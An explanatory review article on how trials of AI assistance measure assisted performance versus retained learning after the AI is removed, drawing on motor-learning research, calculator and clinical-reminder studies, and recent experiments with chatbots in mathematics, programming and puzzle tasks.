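# Assisted performance and retained learning as outcomes of AI assistance trials

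## What is the difference between assisted performance and retained learning?

Suppose a woman who has never queried a database does a set of exercises with the help of an AI model such as ChatGPT and scores 90 out of 100. A week later she does a similar set without the model and scores 55. The first score measures assisted performance, which is what she can do with the model, and the second measures retained learning, which is what she can do by herself a week later. Anyone who runs a trial of AI assistance has to choose which of these to measure, or find the money to measure both, and the choice matters because people can do well on one and badly on the other.

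Her 90 measures *assisted performance*, which is how well a person does a task while the AI is available, and her 55 measures *unassisted performance*, which is how well she does it once the AI is gone. Because the second test came after a delay, it also gives evidence about *retained learning*, a lasting change in what a person can do. The time from the end of practice to that test is the *retention interval*. If the second test had set a different kind of problem, such as repairing somebody else's faulty query, it would have measured *transfer*, which is applying what she learned to a task different from the one she practised.

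The drop from 90 to 55 does not by itself show that the woman lost any skill. If she would have scored 20 before she started, she learned a good deal. If a similar beginner who spent the same time with a textbook would have scored 70 a week later, she learned something, but less than she could have. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses separate symbols for these quantities. Y is the immediate output, K₀ and K₁ are a person's unassisted capability before and after a period of using the tool, and learning is the difference, ΔK = K₁ − K₀. With a starting score of 20, the woman's Y is 90 and her ΔK is 35, but the same Y is also compatible with a ΔK of zero.

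In the experiment behind *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people played a round of a board game with an AI's advice and 100 played it without. The advised players finished with more discs on the board, averaging 27.26 out of 64 against 21.52. In later rounds, when nobody had the AI, they had no reliable advantage. Among 97 players for whom the researchers compared the two scores, those who did better with the AI tended to do worse without it (a rank correlation of −0.307, on a scale from −1 to 1). Weaker players may have handed more of the game to the model, so this does not prove that the advice did harm. But nobody could have used the assisted scores to pick out the stronger players. Asking the players would not have helped either, because after the unassisted play, those who had had advice rated their own success higher than the others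 did.

Yet *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports a trial in which students with AI access learned more in the same study time and scored higher on unassisted tests, both immediately and a week later. Students can therefore score well with AI assistance whether or not they retain what they studied.

### Performance and learning

Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots existed. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed decades of research on the distinction in *Learning Versus Performance*. They define learning as relatively permanent changes in behaviour or knowledge that survive a period of disuse and carry over to new settings. They define performance as the temporary fluctuations that can be measured during practice or immediately after it. They conclude that performance is "often an unreliable index" of learning.

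Performance can overstate learning or understate it. The classic case of learning without performance is an experiment that Tolman and Honzik published in 1930, in which three groups of rats were put in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the goal, one never did, and one found food only from day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the group that never found food. Once the food appeared, its errors fell at once to about the level of the group that had always found it. The rats had been learning the maze for ten days, but their behaviour had not shown it. Soderstrom and Bjork give a human example, in which a newcomer who takes the bus to work every day learns the route, but no one can tell until she has to drive.

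Tired people can also learn without their performance showing it. In a 1969 study of ladder climbing, people who got little rest between attempts climbed fewer rungs during training than people who got plenty, but caught up on a delayed test.

For AI trials, the more worrying error is to treat good performance as evidence of learning. Practising one thing repeatedly in a single block usually produces better results on the day than spreading the practice out, but worse results later. A teacher who judged the two schedules by the day's results would therefore pick the wrong one. A meta-analysis, which is a statistical pooling of earlier results, covered 69 studies of ChatGPT and similar tools and reported a large effect on "student learning". *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) argues that this effect probably reflects immediate success on the tasks.

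Soderstrom and Bjork's distinction between performance and learning differs slightly from the distinction between assisted and unassisted work. They count a test taken straight after practice as performance, whether or not the person has tools. If the woman with the database exercises had put the model away and taken a quiz in the same hour, the quiz would have measured her unassisted performance but not how much she would retain. To measure retained learning, a researcher has to take away the AI and let time pass.

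### Effects with a technology and effects of it

Salomon, Perkins and Globerson (1991), in *Partners in Cognition*, distinguished the effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person works in partnership with it, from the effects *of* it, which remain when the person works without it. They called what remains a "cognitive residue". *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* gives the example of a pianist who may play more rhythmically while a metronome ticks, and may or may not have better rhythm afterwards.

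Effects with a technology appear in assisted performance, and researchers look for effects of it in a later unassisted test. Salomon and colleagues asked whether ability belongs to the individual or to the joint system of person and machine, and set out a view for each answer. On the joint-system view, the woman's 90 reflects a genuine ability, which belongs to her and the model together and lasts only as long as they work together. Salomon and colleagues also argued that both kinds of effect depend on whether the person engages mindfully with the tool. If so, an AI model has no fixed effect on learning for a trial to discover, and much would depend on how people use it.

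### How a trial puts numbers on either outcome

In a *randomized trial*, researchers use chance to decide who gets the AI. The groups then start out alike on average, including in K₀, so any later difference larger than chance could produce is due to the AI. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of AI access on learning by comparing K₁ between the groups, even without a starting score. The estimate is relative to what the other group did, so a group can learn a great deal with an AI and still learn less than the other group.

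An *uplift study* is an experiment that compares people who have AI access with people who do not, often to judge misuse risk, the risk that the AI will help someone cause harm. In most misuse studies, the people without the AI form an *internet-only group*, which can use the web but no AI model. The AI group can usually use the web too, so the comparison shows what the model adds to a search engine.

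Researchers report the differences in several units, which are easy to confuse. A *percentage point* is one step on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. If one group averages 60 percent on a test and another averages 49 percent, the second score is 11 percentage points lower than the first, or about 18 percent lower. Fan's review of AI trials reports a difference of 11 percentage points on a test 45 days after study, and a 17 percent fall in exam scores for the best-known result, which comes from high-school mathematics.

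A *standard deviation (SD) effect* is the difference between the group averages divided by the spread of the scores:

d = (average of AI group − average of comparison group) / standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation makes it possible to compare tests with different scales. One set of trials in Fan's review, with 1,222 participants in total, found an effect of about −0.42 SD on unassisted performance. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 marks, that would be a loss of about 6 marks. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical person from the AI group would be at about the 34th percentile of the comparison group. An SD effect depends on how spread out the scores are, so it doesn't measure an absolute amount of skill. The same 6 marks would be a larger effect among people whose scores were closer together.

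### What "unassisted" leaves in place

"Unassisted" can describe different conditions. A closed-book exam takes away the AI, the web, the textbook and the student's own notes. Someone who loses access only to an AI model, because the company closes the account or the service goes down, usually still has a search engine and probably the model's earlier answers. The woman who scored 55 might have scored 75 with a browser open. Both scores would measure her performance under particular conditions, and neither would be her true ability. An unassisted score means little unless the report lists what the person was still allowed to use.

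For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts with experience of uplift studies. One pointed out that people in a control group always have some technology. Programmers already had software that completed their lines before the coding assistant Copilot existed, so a trial of Copilot measures its advantage over that software. Another expert expected more cheating than in a drug trial, especially in groups allowed to use the internet but not AI, because patients who aren't given the drug probably can't get it, whereas anyone with a web browser can open a chatbot. Some researchers therefore block sites or hand out restricted laptops.

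Retained learning can only be measured by testing the AI group after the model is taken away. An internet-only group's unassisted score cannot replace that test. Both groups would be working with a browser and no AI, but only the AI group would have practised with the model first.

### What the word "uplift" conceals

People who write about misuse risk mostly call what they measure "uplift", a word that can refer to either outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an uplift study as a comparison of how people perform a task with access to an AI and how they perform at a relevant baseline, such as the internet without AI. This definition describes assisted performance. Other authors describe a change in the person. The British government's AI Safety Institute (2024), since renamed the AI Security Institute, described its uplift evaluations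 as a way to estimate the effect of models on "bad actor capabilities". It suggested that models might help people more than web search because they can coach users and troubleshoot. Coaching can improve assisted performance without producing retained learning, because a coached user may still be unable to do the task alone.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) defines uplift as a gain in skill but measures assisted performance. It says "real uplift" occurs when an AI system raises the real-world skills of an untrained person to the point of competence at a complex technical task, though the researchers concede that the notion of uplift "is not well defined". They gave ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none with laboratory experience, a common three-day biology procedure. Five had ChatGPT and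 the internet, and five had only the internet. The outcome was whether they completed each stage, with their assigned resources available throughout and an expert to help when they got stuck. The researchers acknowledge that ten people are too few to settle anything. Even a much larger trial of this design would not have measured retained learning, because no one in the ChatGPT group had to repeat the work without ChatGPT.

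The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses similar language in *Latest from the FMF*, which describes a study of whether AI can uplift the laboratory "capabilities of novices". The study also compares people who have the AI with people who have only the internet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) instead uses "capability uplift" to mean AI systems' own ability to do complex research tasks faster and with less need for human expertise.

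*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contains the fullest critique of the term "uplift". It notes that RAND uses the term broadly, for any increase in human performance from AI access, while the AI Safety Institute focuses on bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between versions of a model, with no human in the comparison. Its main objection is that "uplift" presupposes an improvement, whereas access to an AI may also make no difference or make people perform worse. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer for the same reason, though they keep it. *Principles and Guidelines* prefers the neutral "treatment effect", and asks researchers to specify the AI system, the human outcome, the population, and the alternative to which the system was compared.

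The guidelines also warn that when a test measures a skill poorly, higher scores with AI may not show that human capability has improved. This comes closer to the distinction between assisted performance and retained learning, but the recommended wording does not require researchers to make that distinction. A researcher could fill in every blank, with "laboratory skill" as the human outcome, and still not tell the reader whether participants could use AI when the skill was measured. The outcome should also state which resources were available during the test and how long after practice it took place. For the Los Alamos study, it would read "completion of the procedure within two attempts, with ChatGPT, the internet and occasional expert help available, and no delay after practice."

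## What did earlier studies find when an aid was taken away?

In a 1968 experiment, people learned to follow a moving target with a joystick. Some practised while another person physically guided their movements, and they did better during training than those who practised without help. Six weeks later, the people who had practised without help did better. Soderstrom and Bjork report that the guided group retained no more than a group who had only watched.

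Other researchers have since taken away feedback, calculators and computer reminders, with less uniform results.

### Feedback and the guidance hypothesis

A coach usually tells a learner how well each attempt went. Psychologists who study movement call this information *knowledge of results*, and for decades they found that people who got more of it improved faster during practice. When Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter reviewed the research in 1984, they found only a few experiments that had also tested people days later with no feedback. In those experiments, people who had received less feedback made more errors during practice but fewer on the later test.

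This review led to an explanation called the *guidance hypothesis*. Winstein, Pohl and Lewthwaite write in *Effects of physical guidance and knowledge of results on motor learning* that feedback helps people learn when they use it to reduce their errors, but harms learning when they rely on it. Someone who hears the result of every attempt doesn't need to judge for herself whether a movement felt right. This does no harm while the feedback continues, but once it stops she can't tell when she is going wrong.

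In the early experiments, everyone received feedback ten times, so people who got it on one attempt in ten practised 100 times, while people who got it on every attempt practised only ten. The extra practice alone could have produced the first group's better retention.

Schmidt and Shapiro (1988), in *Optimizing Feedback Utilization in Motor Skill Training*, a project for the US Army, had 72 students practise moving a slide along a track in exactly one second. Each student made 140 attempts. An experimenter showed them their times on a graph, either after every attempt or in batches of 5, 10 or 15. The students later did the task without any feedback. The error in the table is how far a student's average time over a short run of attempts was from one second.

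| When students saw their results | Average error during practice | Average error two days later, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| After every attempt | 22.3 ms | 50.6 ms |
| After every 5 attempts | 31.8 ms | between the two extremes |
| After every 10 attempts | 48.4 ms | between the two extremes |
| After every 15 attempts | 52.1 ms | 25.6 ms |

(One sentence in Schmidt and Shapiro's report attaches the two figures in the last column to the wrong groups, but their discussion gives the order shown here.)

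During practice, the students who saw each result immediately had less than half the error of the 15-attempt group. The groups did not differ significantly on a test ten minutes after practice, but two days later the students who had seen each result immediately had about twice the error of the 15-attempt group. The groups differed in how far students' times drifted from the target, but not significantly in how much a student's times varied from one attempt to the next. Schmidt and Shapiro suggested that students who had to wait for the graph had learned to judge their own errors, while the others were drifting without knowing it.

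In another experiment from the same project, one group got feedback on all of its 102 attempts and another got it on every third attempt. Two days later, there was no significant difference between the groups.

Winstein and Schmidt published the best-known experiments in 1990, using a task in which people moved a lever along a set path. Ghodsian, Bjork and Benjamin, in *Evaluating Training During Training*, report that people who had received less feedback during practice did better on a later test without feedback. In one of the experiments, they also did better when the later test gave everyone feedback on every attempt, even though that test was closer to the other group's practice. Similarity between practice and test therefore does not explain that result. Ghodsian and colleagues also report that people learning the programming language LISP retained more after less frequent feedback.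 However, Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) list another of Winstein and Schmidt's experiments among those in which full feedback did not harm learning.

Meta-analyses of these experiments have not confirmed the guidance hypothesis. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021) combined 61 papers covering 2,228 people in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*. They found no significant effect of reduced feedback during practice, soon after it or on a delayed test. They also judged the studies severely underpowered, meaning that most had too few participants to detect an effect of a plausible size. *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change* covers 37 studies and puts the benefit of reduced feedback at 0.06 SD soon after practice and 0.21 SD after a delay. The guidance hypothesis predicts a larger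 benefit after a delay, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.47).

The kind of task may matter too. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learning an unfamiliar way of coordinating their arm joints retained it better after getting feedback on every attempt than after getting it on half of them. The researchers suggest that learners need more feedback when the task is complex, and that most support for the guidance hypothesis comes from simple laboratory tasks. The hypothesis is a good reason to test people without their aid, but it does not reliably predict the result of any particular test.

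### Desirable difficulties

Reduced feedback is one of several conditions that the psychologist Robert Bjork called *desirable difficulties*. They make practice harder and apparent progress slower, but help people remember and apply what they practised. In *Structuring the Conditions of Training to Achieve Elite Performance*, Bjork also lists spreading study over several sessions, mixing different tasks, varying how a task is presented, and having people recall material instead of looking at it again.

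Shea and Morgan's 1979 experiment is the classic test of mixing tasks during practice. People learned three arm movements, each of which involved knocking over three of six small barriers in a set order as fast as possible. Everyone attempted each movement 18 times. One group finished all its attempts at one movement before starting the next, while the other practised the three in an unpredictable order. The first group was faster during practice, but the mixed-order group was faster overall on tests ten minutes and ten days later. The mixed-order group also did better on a movement that neither group had practised.

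Shea and Morgan tested some people in a mixed order and others one movement at a time. Mixed practice had a large advantage on the mixed test, but Ghodsian and colleagues point out that its advantage on the other test was not statistically significant. Familiarity with the mixed order may therefore explain part of the result. A later experiment with 30 college baseball players partly resolves this doubt. For six weeks, two groups had extra batting practice against three types of pitch, one group in blocks of the same type and the other in a random order. The random-order group made fewer solid hits in practice but more on the final tests, whichever order the pitches came in.

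Practising one thing over and over works rather like an aid, even though nobody took a device away from the batters or the people knocking over barriers. It lets people repeat what they did a few seconds ago without working out the movement again. When they come back days later, they have no recent attempt to copy.

Rereading helps people in a similar way, since the answer is always in front of them. Soderstrom and Bjork report a 1978 experiment in which some people studied material repeatedly and others spent most of the time trying to recall it:

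| | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated study | 50% | 23% |
| Repeated recall | 28% | 25% |

The final difference is only two percentage points, so this experiment is weak evidence that recall practice is much better. However, the people who reread lost 27 points in two days and those who practised recall lost 3, which is good evidence that the early test was misleading. Forgetting also differed greatly in a 2003 experiment with a 40-word list. Recall after a week was about 75 percent lower than after five minutes for people who had only studied the list, and about 30 percent lower for people who had practised recalling it.

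Learners tend to prefer the easier conditions. In one survey that Soderstrom and Bjork cite, 93 percent of students thought cramming study into one session was more effective than spacing it out. Bjork warns that supports that prevent mistakes in training may only delay them until the supports are gone, possibly to a time when mistakes are harmful.

He also warns that many difficulties are bad for learners. A difficulty helps only if people can overcome it, which depends on what they already know and how motivated they are. This research doesn't show that taking help away always improves learning, and a beginner who can't make progress alone may learn nothing from struggling.

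### Calculators in school mathematics

The calculator was the first electronic aid to start a long argument about whether schoolchildren would stop learning certain skills. Two meta-analyses addressed this question by considering whether students were allowed to use a calculator in the test as well as in lessons.

In 1986, Hembree and Dessart found that students who used calculators alongside ordinary mathematics teaching generally became better at pencil-and-paper work, both on routine exercises and on problems. The exception was fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average students.

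Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis found that students' calculation and problem-solving improved when they could use calculators in both lessons and tests. Results were mixed when students had to take the test without calculators, although Ellington found no sign that calculators had hindered the development of their skills. The tests with calculators would, on their own, have overstated how much the students had learned.

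These results come from schools where teachers usually kept teaching the underlying methods alongside calculators, so they don't show what would happen to children who had calculators without that teaching.

### Reminders to physicians

*Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man* (McDonald, 1976) tested computer reminders in an outpatient clinic. A computer checked patients' records against a set of rules and printed suggestions for the physician. If a patient was taking a diuretic, for example, the printout might suggest checking blood potassium. Physicians already know most of what such reminders tell them, so they may have little to learn from them.

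Tang's *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man* reports that the system had 390 such rules, and that one group of residents (physicians in postgraduate training) worked with the reminders for about two months while another worked without them, before the groups swapped. The physicians responded to 51 percent of 327 events that called for action when they had reminders, compared with 22 percent of 385 when they did not.

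The swap made it possible to see what happened when the reminders stopped. McDonald found no statistically significant overall effect of the order in which physicians worked with and without reminders. If two months of prompting had taught physicians to notice these events, those who had the reminders first should have kept responding well after losing them, and the order would have affected the results. The physicians may still have learned something, since a small effect could have gone undetected, but there was no sign of a lasting improvement anywhere near as large as the improvement with reminders.

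McDonald concluded that many of the errors were probably due to "man's limitations as a data processor" rather than to correctable deficiencies. On this view, the physicians knew what to do about a patient on a diuretic, but no one can keep track of hundreds of such rules for every patient on a busy day. Physicians in their third year of postgraduate training did not do significantly better than those in their first, which fits this view because two more years of training should have helped if ignorance had been the main problem.

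McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980), in *Physician response to computer reminders*, later gave physicians a chance to learn from the prompts by adding references to the medical literature and keeping copies of the articles nearby. The references did not significantly change how often physicians responded or lead them to read any of the articles.

The reminders are still useful to a clinic whether or not its physicians learn anything from them, but only as long as the clinic keeps the computer running.

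### The delayed test without the aid

The motor-learning experiments established a common design for separating learning from the immediate effects of help. Researchers vary the help during practice, take it away, wait, and then give every group the same test. Schmidt and Shapiro explain that the wait lets temporary effects of the practice conditions wear off, and the equal test conditions ensure that nobody is still getting extra help when researchers measure learning.

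In a 1978 experiment, Hogan and Yanowitz asked some people to guess their own error after each attempt at a movement. On a later test without feedback, these people maintained their accuracy while the others got worse. But only the first group guessed during the test, so guessing may have helped them learn during practice or just helped them perform on the test. Schmidt and Shapiro repeated the experiment with four groups, so that half of the people who had guessed in practice stopped for the test, and half of those who had not guessed started. On a test ten minutes after practice, they found no significant effect of guessing at either stage.

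*Learning-performance distinction and memory processes for motor skills* (2012), a review of motor-learning studies, also concludes that the delay matters just as much. This advice holds even though the pooled evidence on feedback is weak, because a researcher needs the delayed test to find out whether an aid helped, harmed or made no difference.

McDonald's trial followed the design only in part. He removed the aid without setting a separate test or waiting period, and observed what physicians did for their patients during the weeks without reminders. His result is therefore more realistic than one from a laboratory test, but he measured whether physicians acted rather than what they knew. A physician who missed a potassium check might well have given the right answer in an exam.

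## Which AI trials found weaker performance once the AI was removed?

In several trials of AI assistance, people who lost the AI did worse than people who had never had it. By contrast, physicians in McDonald's study of computer reminders seem to have done about as well after losing the reminders as physicians who had not yet had any.

People can do worse once the AI is removed for three reasons. They may have failed to learn something new because the AI did the work that would have taught them. They may still be able to do the task but make less effort for a while after losing the help. Or they may have lost a skill they had before they started using the AI. The reason matters because someone who is only discouraged may recover within hours, without the teaching that someone who never learned the skill would need. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what people could do beforehand,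 how hard they tried on the test, and how they did on another test days or weeks later, which most of the trials didn't include.

### People who learned less

The best-known trial took place in a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. (The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025.) In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered. The students then worked on practice problems and took an exam without books, notes or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards the students' grades.

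Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had just their textbook and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, where students could get help from OpenAI's GPT-4 model with each practice problem. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a much longer prompt containing the correct solution, a list of common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints but never the full answer.

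Students with GPT Base scored 48 percent higher in practice than students without AI, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17 percent lower. All of these percentages are relative to the average score of the students without AI, which was low. Bastani and colleagues give the averages in a working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*:

| Help during practice | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100, without AI |
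|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

(The scores in the last two rows are the average without AI plus the estimated effect of the tool, which allows for students' earlier grades.)

GPT Base raised practice scores by 13.7 marks, or 48 percent, from the control group's average of 28.4. It lowered exam scores by 5.4 marks, or 17 percent, from the control group's average of 32.1. The exam loss is about 0.2 SD, but it could be as small as about 1 mark or as large as about 10. For GPT Tutor, the estimated exam loss was 0.4 of a mark, and the true effect could range from a loss of about 3 marks to a gain of about 2. GPT Tutor's hints seem to have prevented most or all of the harm, but the tool did not detectably improve exam scores, even though it more than doubled practice scores.

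Bastani and colleagues think the GPT Base students were copying. Their most common message was "What is the answer?", and GPT Base answered correctly only 51 percent of the time when the researchers asked it this question. Its logical mistakes lowered students' practice scores but had no detectable effect on their answers to the matching exam problems. If students had been studying the wrong solutions, they should have repeated the mistakes in the exam. On practice problems that GPT Base always got right, its users gained about 36 marks, roughly as many as the GPT Tutor students. A more accurate model would have raised practice scores further, but there is no sign that it would have raised exam scores.

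The students didn't notice these effects. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better.

The exam came within the same 90 minutes as the practice, so the trial measured unassisted performance and not retained learning. Failure to learn is still the most likely explanation for the lower scores. The students had a reason to try because the exam counted towards their grades, and those who copied had missed the practice that the others got.

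Adults can miss out on learning at work in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. None of them had used Trio before, and programmers often have to learn a new library on the job. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The other half were in much the same position as the internet-only group in a misuse study. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

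The paper gives several numbers of participants. Shen and Tamkin aimed for 50, and 53 people finished. They disqualified one who had run out of time on the quiz, which left 26 people with the AI and 26 without for the main comparison. The screen recording of one other participant was missing.

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the comparison group 67 percent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap of 17 percentage points is a quarter of the comparison group's score, so it doesn't mean the same as the 17 percent in the Turkish trial. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer to 15 percentage points. The gap was 0.74 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 in Turkey, but the 0.74 estimate comes from 52 people and is much less precise.

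These programmers gained little from the AI even while they had it. They finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although all 26 completed both tasks and four people in the comparison group did not. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster. But the people without AI had lost time on points of ordinary Python unrelated to Trio, so Shen and Tamkin gave everyone hints on those points in the main trial. The quiz gap in the pilot was 1.7 SD, more than twice as large as in the main trial, so the exact size of either gap deserves little weight.

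The largest difference was on debugging questions. While working on the tasks, the typical person without AI had run into three errors and had to fix them alone, whereas the typical AI user had run into only one. Some AI users still learned a good deal. Seven of them asked the assistant only about concepts and averaged 65 percent on the quiz, while four who had it write all their code averaged 39 percent. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may already have been better or keener programmers.

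In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 percent did so despite strict warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Without these checks, the comparison group would have included many AI users, and the trial would probably have understated the difference between the groups.

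The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later. None of the programmers had used the Trio library before, so the low scores can't reflect the loss of an old skill. They each received $150 whatever they scored, so some may have had little reason to learn the library properly. Several AI users said afterwards that they wished they had paid more attention, and one described feeling "lazy".

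An employer or teacher may have only a person's assisted scores to go on. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, measured how far such scores can mislead. They had 124 people solve logic puzzles, in which the solver puts six objects in order using five clues. Everyone worked alone at first. Then came a 20-minute stage in which about two-thirds of them could give up a fraction of a point to see where one object belonged. In the last stage, everyone worked alone again. (The "AI" was a simulation that always gave the right position.)

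Wu and colleagues counted how many objects people placed correctly per minute, and used each person's rate in the middle stage to predict their rate in the last one. On average, the prediction was 0.22 objects a minute too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for those who had not. The first group managed 3.42 objects a minute in the last stage, so their assisted scores overstated their later ability by about 6 percent. This error is modest, but ranking people by the middle stage would have favoured those who had asked for help.

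People chose whether to ask the AI for help, and those who did may have been slower learners anyway. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is fairer, but the results are weak. From the first stage to the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 objects a minute and people with the cheapest AI help by 1.32, a difference that passes only a lenient statistical test (one-sided, p < 0.10). In the last stage, after a short break, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had the cheapest help took 112 seconds per puzzle, while those who had never had any took 92. Any harm to learning therefore seems to have affected speed rather than accuracy.

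### People who stopped trying

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who have just had a series of instant answers are less willing to work out the next one. They ran three online experiments with 1,222 participants in total. Two used fraction problems, from simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 to ones with three steps, and the third used reading comprehension questions.

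In each experiment, randomly chosen participants got an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-5 in a panel beside the problems. The assistant already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 fraction problems, or five reading questions, the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or for wrong answers. Liu and colleagues therefore treated skipping as a sign that people had given up.

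The table shows results on the last three problems for the 1,058 people who remained after Liu and colleagues excluded those who failed an attention check or could not do the simplest problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
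| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

In their first experiment, Liu and colleagues tried to screen out people who could not do fractions at all by dropping anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems. But the AI group had help with those problems, so people with very weak arithmetic could pass by copying. The screen removed about a quarter of the comparison group and hardly anyone from the AI group, which made the comparison group look better than it should have.

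For the second experiment, the researchers tested people on three easy problems before anyone had the AI, and used the results to screen participants. They also gave the comparison group a side panel that later disappeared, in case the sudden change in the display was distracting. The difference in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 (from 0.45 SD to 0.20), and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Fan's review gives a gap of 0.42 SD for this set of trials, which matches the reading experiment but is about twice the gap in the second experiment, the largest and most careful of the three.

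Giving up explains only part of the lower scores. Even if the AI group had solved all the extra problems they skipped, they would have made up only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest came from wrong answers. Some of these may have been careless, but the comparison group had also just had more practice. They had worked through a dozen problems and seen the correct solutions to the ones they got wrong, which is a useful refresher for most adults, who learned fractions long ago.

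In the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65 percent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 percent. Some of this gap could reflect differences between the people who chose each approach. People who had the assistant but didn't use it solved 89 percent, while the comparison group solved 77 percent, although neither had used AI. Those who ignored the assistant must have differed in some other way, perhaps by being more determined, even though the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start.

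Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary work feels slow. If so, the feeling might fade within the hour, or it might build up in someone who uses AI every day. The experiments can't show which, because they lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately. Participants also had unusually little reason to keep trying, because their pay did not depend on their answers. A student in an exam or an employee with a deadline has more reason to persist.

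### Does the gap last?

The tests described so far took place within minutes of the AI's removal. *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch* (2025), Barcaui's randomized trial with undergraduates, is the source of the 45-day test in Fan's review. Students who had used ChatGPT in their coursework scored 11 percentage points lower on that test, and Liu and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that such losses can last. Discouragement after losing a chatbot is unlikely to last six weeks, so these students had probably retained less of what they studied. They may have learned less at the time or forgotten more afterwards, and only an additional test at the end of the coursework could distinguish the two. A single trial can't establish how common the effect is, and other trials with delayed tests have found that AI users kept their gains.

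Other researchers have looked for lasting effects in the records of students who chose for themselves whether to use AI. Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used data from ALEKS, an online mathematics program, to compare word problems, which students can quickly paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which they have to solve by moving things around on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems. The drop was 31 percent for high-school students, and there was no detectable change among fifth-graders, who have less freedom to use a chatbot.

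The researchers then looked at a test that colleges use to place students in mathematics courses, which some students take under supervision and others take at home. Over the same eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem, again relative to graph problems, fell by 25 percent on supervised tests and rose by 85 percent on unsupervised ones. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A starting score of 60 percent on word problems would have become about 53 percent under supervision and about 74 percent at home.

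Many of the unsupervised scores seem to reflect work done with AI assistance. A college that looked only at unsupervised scores would have concluded that its new students were getting better at word problems, when the supervised tests suggested they were getting worse.

This is weaker evidence about learning than a randomized trial would give. Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who used AI. The study times and the test answers came from different sets of students, so no one can follow a student from hurried homework to a failed test. There was also no fixed delay between practice and the supervised test. The fall on supervised tests rests on 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from 2 percent to 44 percent. (Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.)

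Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI could have lowered supervised scores and raised unsupervised ones at the same time. But the two changes could have different causes. The rise in unsupervised scores at home is good evidence that students consult AI during the test. The fall in supervised scores might instead reflect something else, such as a change in how schools taught word problems during and after the pandemic. However, scores on the two kinds of problem did not diverge significantly on supervised tests before ChatGPT came out, which counts against that explanation.

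University of Maryland researchers assigned AI at random but did not remove it before measuring the results. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Jing Liu (not the Grace Liu who led the experiments on fractions), Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors in autumn 2025. The university wanted evidence before giving its AI assistant to all 40,000 of its students, so half of the instructors added it to their courses (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The assistant answered questions using course materials that the instructor had picked.

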